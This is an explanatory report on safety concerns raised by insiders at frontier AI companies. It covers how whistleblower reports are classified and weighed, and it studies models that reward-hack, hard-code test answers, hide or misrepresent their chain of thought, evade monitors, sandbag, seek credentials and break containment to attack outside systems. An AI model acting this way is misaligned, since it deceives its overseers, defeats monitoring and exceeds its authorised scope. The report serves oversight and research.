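# Safety concerns reported from inside frontier AI companies: model misbehaviour, process gaps and competitive pressure

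## Who reports, what kinds of concern there are, and how much weight a report bears

Frontier AI companies are the small number of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come up most often. Since 2024, current and former staff have told legislators, journalists and the public about safety problems that outsiders had little chance of seeing. Some did so under their own names, in hearings, resignation essays and open letters such as the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. Others spoke to reporters anonymously.

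An "insider" is a current or former employee, contractor or board member who knows a company's work at first hand. The definition includes contractors because some of them see a great deal of that work, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) leaves open whether legal protection for whistleblowers should cover them.

### How a model gets from training to release

A model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns patterns from a very large body of data. Developers then refine it in post-training, which increasingly accounts for gains in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international review by scientists. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher score. If the score misses what the researchers wanted, the model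 can do well on it without behaving as they expected, as the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains. When a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking. One way to catch it is to read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts.

The developer periodically saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint, and testers check it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs that it ignores its instructions. These tests run under containment, the technical limits meant to keep a model away from outside systems. A company's safety framework is its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Its system card, published with the model, describes the tests, risks and safeguards.

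A good test result is weaker evidence than it seems, because training may continue afterwards and customers may not get the checkpoint that passed. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often before the public gets it and sometimes without the public ever getting it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) confines the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that writes research code, produces training data or runs evaluations for the company, even if customers can buy it too. The broader definition suits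 insiders' reports better, because insiders usually worry about access rather than whether the model is on sale.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy document of November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. The Chinese technology site IT之家, drawing on that document, reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that during internal deployment OpenAI's staff may let a model reach the wider internet, the Slack messaging system, code and internal infrastructure. Outsiders see none of this. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often improve a public product when its problems become visible, but internal deployment generates no such signals.

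A company can decide not to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not meet the company's own standard for staying within its authorised scope. Nearly two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Companies publish little about who can see what at each stage of a model's development and use. Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose the number and seniority of the people with access. Roughly, though, different people see different stages. The researchers and engineers on a training run can read its logs and chains of thought. Evaluation staff, and some outside testers, know how long the tests took and which checkpoint they ran on. During internal deployment, many technical staff may use the model, but only a security or monitoring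 team can see what it does across the company. Executives, and sometimes a safety committee or the board, see the documents behind the release decision. After release, the workers who label conversations see what users ask for and what they get. Hardly anyone sees every stage, so an insider who is right about one may be guessing about the next.

### Four kinds of concern

Model misbehaviour is conduct by a model that its developer did not intend and would not approve, whether in training, testing, internal use or public use. A process gap is a safety step that somebody skipped, shortened or overruled, or that had too few people to carry it out. Competitive pressure is the push to train or release models sooner because rivals, customers or investors will not wait. Often the pressure produces the gap, which lets the misbehaviour through.

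Being kept from speaking is a concern outside the chain. It covers anything that stops an insider from reporting a problem, such as a dismissal, a hunt for leakers, or a non-disparagement agreement (a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company). It does not necessarily make any model more dangerous, but it determines whether anyone hears about the other concerns.

Because of the chain, most reports fit several kinds at once. A workable rule is to classify a report by what the insider revealed that outsiders could not otherwise have found out. If the insider revealed both an act and the motive for it, the act determines the kind. Competitive pressure is then the main kind only when the insider revealed the pressure but no particular missed step.

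In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported for the New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives with worries about poor monitoring of new models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The story involves competitive pressure, a process gap and model misbehaviour, but it belongs with the process gaps because what the insiders added was the warning and its rejection. The public already knew about the break-out, and the release date was only the reason the executives gave.

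The same rule puts an Axios report of 24 November 2026 in a different category, model misbehaviour, because nobody outside the companies could have known what it described. More than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which had concealed how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations in tests. Employees also feared that their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, but that fear is about motives and isn't tied to a specific event.

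### Sixteen anonymous cases, sorted

According to The Information, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) started in Berlin to research and campaign for the protection of whistleblowers at AI companies. It is therefore an advocate, but its collection of cases is useful. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers March 2025 to February 2026 and lists 16 of the 30 anonymous disclosures that AIWI selected and tracked as AI safety cases. For each of the 16, it describes what happened, who the sources were and what followed. The kinds in the table come from applying the rule above to AIWI's descriptions, not from AIWI itself.

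| Company | Case | Date | Main kind | Sources, as AIWI describes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive Sam Altman allegedly lied to the board | Mar 2025 | Process gap | More than 250 interviews, some with named people |
| OpenAI | Company cut safety testing from months to days | Apr 2025 | Process gap | Eight people familiar with the testing |
| xAI | DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting unit, used the chatbot Grok to monitor federal workers | Apr 2025 | None of the four | Nearly 20 people, including federal employees |
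| xAI | An employee altered Grok's instructions; antisemitic posts | May and Jul 2025 | Process gap | Employees, with code analysis and a legal letter |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth model fell short; a special version went to benchmarks | May–Aug 2025 | Competitive pressure | Engineers |
| xAI | Pentagon contract without the typical vetting | Jul–Sep 2025 | None of the four | A former Pentagon official and defence analysts |
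| Meta | Policy permitted "sensual" chatbot talk with children | Aug 2025 | Process gap | One employee, with an internal document |
| xAI | Workers saw requests for child sexual abuse material, and some output | Sep 2025 | Model misbehaviour | More than 30 current and former workers |
| OpenAI | Subpoenas to nonprofit critics | Sep–Oct 2025 | Kept from speaking | Named nonprofit leaders, one named employee, unnamed sources |
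| OpenAI | Company held back research on job losses | Dec 2025 | Kept from speaking | Four people, with an internal memo |
| OpenAI | Stargate data-centre project stalled | Jul 2025–Feb 2026 | None of the four | Three people directly involved |
| Anthropic | Pentagon demanded fewer limits on military use | From Jan 2026 | Competitive pressure | Six people, including Pentagon and administration officials |
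| xAI | Management pushed sexual content in Grok despite safety teams' warnings | Feb 2026 | Process gap | More than half a dozen former employees, with documents |
| OpenAI | Company built a custom ChatGPT to trace leaks | Feb 2026 | Kept from speaking | One person |
| OpenAI | Company dissolved its Mission Alignment team | Feb 2026 | Process gap | Insiders, number not given |
| xAI | Half of the founding team left | Feb 2026 | Competitive pressure | Current and former staff |

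Counted by kind and company, the cases come out like this:

| Main kind | OpenAI | xAI | Meta | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process gap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Competitive pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Kept from speaking | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model misbehaviour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None of the four | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 16 |

The bottom row differs from AIWI's own figures. AIWI's *Case Studies* and the announcement of the collection both give OpenAI six cases and xAI five. With Meta's two and Anthropic's one, that makes 14, so two cases are missing. The timeline at the top of AIWI's list omits two OpenAI cases and one xAI case, but that would leave five cases for each company, so it does not fully explain the discrepancy.

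Some of these classifications are debatable. Meta's chatbot policy was a failure of review rather than model misbehaviour, because Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it, and a chatbot that followed it did what its developer allowed. Grok's antisemitic posts were model misbehaviour, but they were public, and insiders added an explanation of how the faulty instructions had got there. Competitive pressure is only the closest fit for the Anthropic case, since the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, not an earlier release, but xAI had already agreed to terms that Anthropic was resisting. The subpoenas went to critics outside OpenAI, so they fit only loosely among cases of insiders being kept from speaking.

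Several cases have little to do with safety. The Stargate case concerns the money, sites and staff of a construction project. The Behemoth case concerns a disappointing product and a flattering benchmark entry, the xAI departures are mostly about management and working hours, and OpenAI's unpublished research dealt with jobs. AIWI elsewhere describes its anonymous cases as concerning safety risks "and leadership", which is a broader category than safety alone.

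Four more cases rely largely on people outside the companies: federal employees for the DOGE case, a former contracting official for xAI's Pentagon deal, officials for the dispute with Anthropic, and nonprofit leaders for the subpoenas. The nonprofit leaders gave their names, so the subpoena case relies little on anonymous sources.

Of the remaining eight, four are about OpenAI, three about xAI and one about Meta. Six of these are process gaps, which fairly reflects what anonymous insiders told the press that year, mostly that safety work had shrunk or that somebody had overruled it. There is only one case of model misbehaviour, probably because AIWI's period ended before the containment failures that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026.

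AIWI sorts its six named cases differently, finding two recurring categories, product safety risks and the suppression of knowledge about AI risks. The product safety cases involve a driver-assistance feature at Tesla, a search engine that Google planned for China, Facebook's algorithms and Microsoft's image generator. The suppression cases are Timnit Gebru's research at Google and Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI, which led to the Right to Warn letter. Suppression of knowledge corresponds closely to being kept from speaking, but the product safety category combines what a product did with why nobody stopped it. That may not matter much for a product already on sale, since the harm is visible. It matters when a company shortens its tests, because no product has hurt anyone yet and no finding has been suppressed, so the case fits neither category well.

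### Grading the evidence

AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate any of these reports. It indexes them and leaves the weighing to readers. How an account became public gives an initial indication of its weight, which the details then raise or lower.

Sworn testimony carries the most weight on matters of fact, because witnesses can be penalised for lying. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026). Sworn answers can still be uninformative, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own adversary'* (2026).

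A formal setting also adds little weight to a forecast. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the same hearing that he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, an opinion nobody can check yet. The South Korean site OhmyNews' *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언* quotes Kokotajlo on a culture of racing that he saw himself at OpenAI and still hears about from friends at OpenAI and Anthropic. What he saw is first-hand evidence about his time there, but what his friends tell him is hearsay, however well placed they are.

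Company documents come next, and for a single event they can outrank testimony. The best are documents written before any dispute began and admissions that damage the company. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* relates that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and sought credentials without authorisation, and that it set up a process through which any employee can flag such an incident. A company has little reason to invent such incidents, but it does have reasons to choose which ones it discloses. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Amber Scorah and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, argues that under voluntary rules a company shares what it wants and hides the rest.

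Documents also help to show which parts of a report are better supported. Frenkel and colleagues read the emails, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the employees gave warnings and that executives put the schedule first. The claim that no extra security followed rests on the employees' word. According to the reprint in DT Next, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for raising it. This general reply neither confirms nor refutes the particular claim.

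A named statement lets readers check where the speaker worked and what he or she could have seen, but many such statements describe few events. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay warning that the erosion of its principles "may already be underway". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter saying that the world was in peril. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes both, and neither quotation describes anything a third party could look up. Knowing who made a claim does not settle a dispute either. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it said they had mishandled sensitive information, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The three deny exceeding the mandates of their jobs, and the dispute remains unresolved until someone produces records.

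Several anonymous sources can support a claim if each knows it independently, as eight people who took part in the testing would. Eight people who heard the same talk at lunch are closer to a single witness. Readers can seldom tell which kind of source a report relies on, so the company's response matters. After the Axios report of November 2026, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that might delay releases, and Anthropic said it had postponed a phase of pre-training to strengthen safety. Exame notes that neither announced a general halt. These responses support the claim that the companies were worried, but they do not confirm what the sources said about particular models.

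A single anonymous source is the weakest route for a concern to reach the public. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, August 2026) relied on one "source familiar" for the claim that the Hugging Face attack had changed thinking across the AI companies. The accompanying remark about real concern among researchers came from Dan Shipper, who runs a different company, Every, and so was passing on what he had heard. Meta's chatbot policy also reached the press through one anonymous employee, but it is among the best-confirmed cases in AIWI's list because the employee had the document and Meta acknowledged that it was real.

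Events that follow a report are weaker evidence of its effect than they seem. AIWI notes that French police raided xAI's offices days after the article about sexual content in Grok. Police usually prepare a raid for longer than that, and the timing alone cannot show that the article caused it.

### Who speaks, and what silence means

The risk of retaliation and career damage keeps many people quiet. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists of notable cases in other industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent faced retaliation, and 43 to 57 per cent suffered career damage. (The ranges allow for missing information.) Only 13 per cent sought anonymity, quite unlike the AI cases, but Beri and Baker attribute this largely to their sample, since famous cases tend to involve named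 people. The sample also includes only people whose tips succeeded, so it leaves out those who decided not to report and those whom nobody believed. The October dismissals at OpenAI may well have given colleagues a new reason to hesitate, whichever side is right about them.

Companies also differ in how much information gets out, and in whether it comes from staff or from the company itself. OhmyNews counts 13 incidents up to late September 2026 in which AI systems escaped containment: five at OpenAI, four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta. Google has no cases in AIWI's list, while xAI has six there but none in the OhmyNews count. Part of the difference is timing, since AIWI's list stops in February. But AIWI's list also depends on people speaking out, while the incident count depends on companies disclosing voluntarily. A company could be missing from both because it has no problems,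 or because its staff are loyal and it publishes nothing.

Journalists then choose among the accounts that reach them. The New York Times requires an unnamed source's information to be newsworthy as well as credible, according to the note on anonymous sources that accompanies Frenkel and colleagues' article. A story about a famous chief executive or a quarrel with the Pentagon is easily newsworthy, but one about a slow decline in the quality of test reports might not be.

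Concerns that a company fixes internally usually never reach a reporter. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* says that three-quarters of the people who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, because OpenAI publicly said that it had acted on concerns raised by its own researchers, as Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how often companies ignore warnings and undercounts the problems. A lack of reports about a company, especially about its internal deployments, is not evidence that it is safe.

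### The sceptics' case

People have long discounted whistleblowers who hold a grudge. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least 33 per cent of their cases and a moral motive in at least 87 per cent, so at least a fifth had both. Their sources were interviews and press accounts, in which whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves favourably, though Beri and Baker say they tried to correct for this. A grudge affects what a person leaves out or emphasises more than whether an email exists, so it should count heavily against a single unnamed source without documents, but very little against Meta's policy document.

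A second suspicion is that companies issue warnings to promote themselves. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for public release, Kutuzov asked in *Particularly dangerous* whether this was a skilful way to build interest before the company sold its shares to the public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) similarly points out that the companies have warned of extreme danger for years while their business grew enormously. The suspicion is reasonable when an executive calls a model frighteningly powerful, but it fits badly with an employee's report that nobody was monitoring the tests, which gives customers no reason to pay more. Some reports combine a claim that could help sales with one that would not. The Axios report of November 2026, for example, described models that were better than anything on sale but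 also hard to control.

The hardest objection to answer is that insiders exaggerate. Most people at these companies remain confident that they can steer the technology without great damage, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) pointed out in the middle of that February's resignations. Those who speak are a minority, and perhaps a worried one by temperament. Tips in general have a poor yield, too: Beri and Baker cite about 24,980 to the Securities and Exchange Commission in the 2024 financial year, and 47 people who received awards. (An award is a stricter test than truth, so the share of accurate tips must be higher than those figures suggest.)

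Reports of events need to be judged separately from forecasts. Colleagues' optimism is a fair reason to doubt Coxon's prediction about human extinction, but it has no bearing on whether a company shortened its tests. The OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring may have been right, given the attack at Hugging Face. But the case doesn't show how reliable such warnings are, because reporters went looking for early warnings after the attack, and nobody has counted the warnings that no disaster followed.

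## Models that cheat, deceive or hide their reasoning in training and testing

Only one of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases is mainly about a model's behaviour. Later in 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described models that cheat on their tasks and hide their reasoning. Many spoke anonymously, but a few gave their names. Both companies have published enough about their models for readers to check much of what the staff described.

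### How training rewards cheating

Suppose a company wants a model to get better at programming. It asks the model to write a program that finds the length of the shortest round trip through any given list of towns. The company tests the program on three lists for which it already knows the answers (14, 31 and 52 kilometres). The program earns a point if it gets all three right, and nothing otherwise.

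Solving the problem honestly is hard, but a model that can see the tests can easily cheat by writing a program that checks for the three lists and returns 14, 31 or 52. The program passes the tests but is useless for any other list.

Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts. In 980 it tries to solve the problem, and 1 in 20 of those works, which makes 49 passes. In the other 20 it writes the cheating program, and all 20 pass. Cheating is 2 per cent of the attempts but 29 per cent of the passes (20 out of 69). Training adjusts the model towards whatever passed. If the next 1,000 attempts had the same mix as those passes, about 290 would be cheats, and they would make up 89 per cent of the new passes. One round later, cheats would make up 99 per cent of the passes.

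Real training moves in much smaller steps, and honest attempts improve with practice, which counteracts the drift towards cheating. But training will tend to favour cheating as long as it passes more often than honest work. The worst case is a task with a mistake in its tests that no correct program can pass, so every program that passes is cheating. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because a cheating program that passes gets the same score as an honest one.

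Developers call a task of this kind, together with its tools and scoring, an environment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their environments as a source of the security incidents in the summer of 2026. A model that learns to chase the score in an environment can carry that habit into other work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model of the company's Opus class on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. Afterwards, in simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computer systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The researchers ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model before this training and on several public models, and none behaved as badly.

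The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because Anthropic chose the environments because they were flawed, and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour.

### Why developers read the chain of thought

Anyone who reads the program in the towns example can see the cheat, but cheating is much harder to spot in a task with thousands of steps. The model's chain of thought is often the quickest place to look, because a model that is about to cheat may well write that it will. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the model writes its steps to a scratch pad and then works from that text to produce the next ones. The text is therefore part of the work, at least on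 problems that the model can't solve without it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

The text may not contain everything that drives the model, though. Gizmodo notes that a mid-2025 paper co-authored by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

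Training can stop the chain of thought from revealing cheating. In the earlier example of 20 cheating attempts, if the company also scored the chain of thought and took the point away whenever it mentioned cheating, only the attempts that didn't mention it would still earn the point. The model would learn to leave cheating out of its chain of thought while cheating as often as before. Developers therefore try to avoid scoring the chain of thought at all.

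A model's design can also make its reasoning unreadable. In early September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra as a "looped Transformer", in which one block of the network processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. This saves computing power, but nobody can read the reasoning in those repeated passes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Both critics had left OpenAI and were giving expert opinions on a news report, while the company's staff knew more about the design.

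A subtler failure is when a model writes plenty of reasoning that is a poor guide to its behaviour. Anthropic encountered this after several of its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company at first mostly took this at face value. Researchers then reran the model from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

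If weakening a belief does not change what the model does, the belief was probably not the reason for doing it. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It also found that a new monitor that reads chains of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's own account was misleading. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

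### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

The widest-ranging report so far from inside Anthropic and OpenAI is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios and based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers and made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

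The public has already seen some of that power. Mills points to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

The sources had two technical worries. The first was that as models become more capable, they get better at gaming their rewards in reinforcement learning, and will bypass safety restrictions if that raises the score. The second was that the most advanced models show less of their work in their chain of thought when they reach complicated conclusions. Researchers said that some models had hidden their reasoning entirely or had written a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. One researcher told Mills that if models became smarter than people, they "will in fact be able to trick us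 successfully".

Nobody had found a technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could still find one, while others were unconvinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff also debated whether to keep the strongest models for internal deployment. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, which was to give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Employees of several companies felt their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

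An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) describes measures that OpenAI published on 18 November. OpenAI now requires frontier models to be trained in environments cut off from the internet, and it assesses risks at several stages of development. It also disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. The pause is the strongest support for the claim that some models were hard to contain, because OpenAI gave specific dates and lost time as a result.

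Anthropic's spokesperson disagreed with one of the proposed remedies, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. IBTimes UK found no specific response in the report from executives to the fear that they would choose profit over safety.

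Mills describes the two technical problems without providing transcripts, test results or the names of the models. Readers can't tell how often a model hid its reasoning, or whether a researcher had told it to try. It is also unclear how many of the sources saw this happen themselves, and some of the people who described the debate over training are from outside the companies.

A hearing could fill some of these gaps. After the report appeared, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year.

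### What the companies' documents show about cheating

Until then, the best way to check the anonymous sources' claims is against what the companies have written about other models. Anthropic has published more detail about reinforcement learning than the sources gave.

In February 2026, researchers training Claude Mythos Preview saw signs of reward hacking. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in training environments that did have one. It was also adding too many disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour, and changed the environments.

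Notes to an imaginary reviewer are harmless in themselves, and researchers found them because they weren't hidden. The disclaimers are more troubling. A company that sees a model misreport its work will want to reward honesty, but to do that it has to score honesty, and the model can learn to score well without being honest.

A larger problem followed in the spring, when Anthropic was making new environments faster than it could check them. Human reviewers had to rule on every one that the automated review flagged. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as opportunities to cheat, so the share that the review found to reward cheating may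 be lower. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in training.

Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's own risk report, which says that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well as Mythos. An earlier error had already affected Opus 4.6 on a smaller scale. Redwood, which does research on AI safety, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the earlier error. That criticism is hard to answer, because the same kind of mistake happened again. The 8 per cent figure does not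 show how much the exposure changed what the models write.

So the claim that training rewards cheating is well supported, but it is less clear whether cheating is getting worse. In *Reward Hacking*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card give results for coding problems that could not be solved without cheating. Mythos Preview cheated at a rate of 37.5 per cent, and at 20 per cent when told not to, but both rates were lower than those of all the company's previous models. Mills' sources said that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards, though such models could still do it less often. Rare cheating may be worse than frequent cheating if it is much harder to detect.

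### What they show about hidden reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warned that the model's "monitorability" was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so people or programs reading its chain of thought were less likely to detect misconduct. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected.

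Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure whether a model could alter its chain of thought on request. For reasoning of medium length, Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A higher rate is worse, because reasoning that a model can alter on request is harder to trust.

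The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reached similar conclusions. It found that Astra could solve much harder problems than its predecessors without showing its reasoning, and that the reasoning it did show was more compressed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI is confident the looped design did not cause the change. If that is right, avoiding such designs will not make models' reasoning as easy to read as it was before.

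OpenAI staff said publicly that this troubled them. Tomek Korbak, a member of its technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried by the trend" and that monitoring of this kind had no good substitute. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, called for shared limits across the industry to avoid "races to the bottom". CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* reports that Pachocki, asked in August about models that might disable or completely evade their monitors, had called the worry "very valid". On this point, these employees are stronger witnesses than the anonymous sources because they currently work at OpenAI and spoke under their own names about published measurements.

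Most of the evasion happened because testers had asked for it, so the results show that Astra can evade monitoring but give little evidence of how often it does so unprompted. Astra did sometimes cut or alter its visible reasoning when it had only learned that somebody was monitoring it. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. In most tests of conduct, Astra did better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

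That zero should be read with caution, because in AISI's own simulations Astra carried out a complete attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The rate fell substantially once the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits. The two tests disagree on which model stays within its limits better, and publishing only OpenAI's would have given a much more favourable impression of Astra. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI and AISI set up their tests differently.

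None of these documents fully confirms the "cover story" that Mills' sources described. The closest case is Mythos 5's talk of a simulation, where Anthropic found weak evidence that what the model wrote differed from its internal state, and no sign that it had tried to conceal its actions or evade oversight. The published record therefore contains stronger evidence of incomplete and sometimes biased reasoning than of deliberate deception. However, Mills' sources were describing newer and stronger models, which may behave differently.

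### Whether the problem can be fixed

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

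Anthropic's newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has also had Claude search for ways to reduce such failures, and calls the results encouraging. It cautions, however, that the failures were narrow and that it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

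All these results are less reliable because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo say that this could have distorted their figures, and that their findings depend on being able to read and trust the chain of thought. Anthropic has a related difficulty because its newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. Its checks before release also did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly.

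The disagreement among staff is largely about whether a company can tell when a model is merely performing for a test. If it can, a fall from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent is real progress, and more work should bring more of it. If it can't, a low rate might mean only that the model has become better at spotting tests. Reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to find out which is true, and that method became less reliable with Astra. This doesn't prove that training has to stop, but good test scores alone should not reassure the people who want to stop it.

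### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety concerns, including deception, led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The company announced the decision on 28 September. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about its work.

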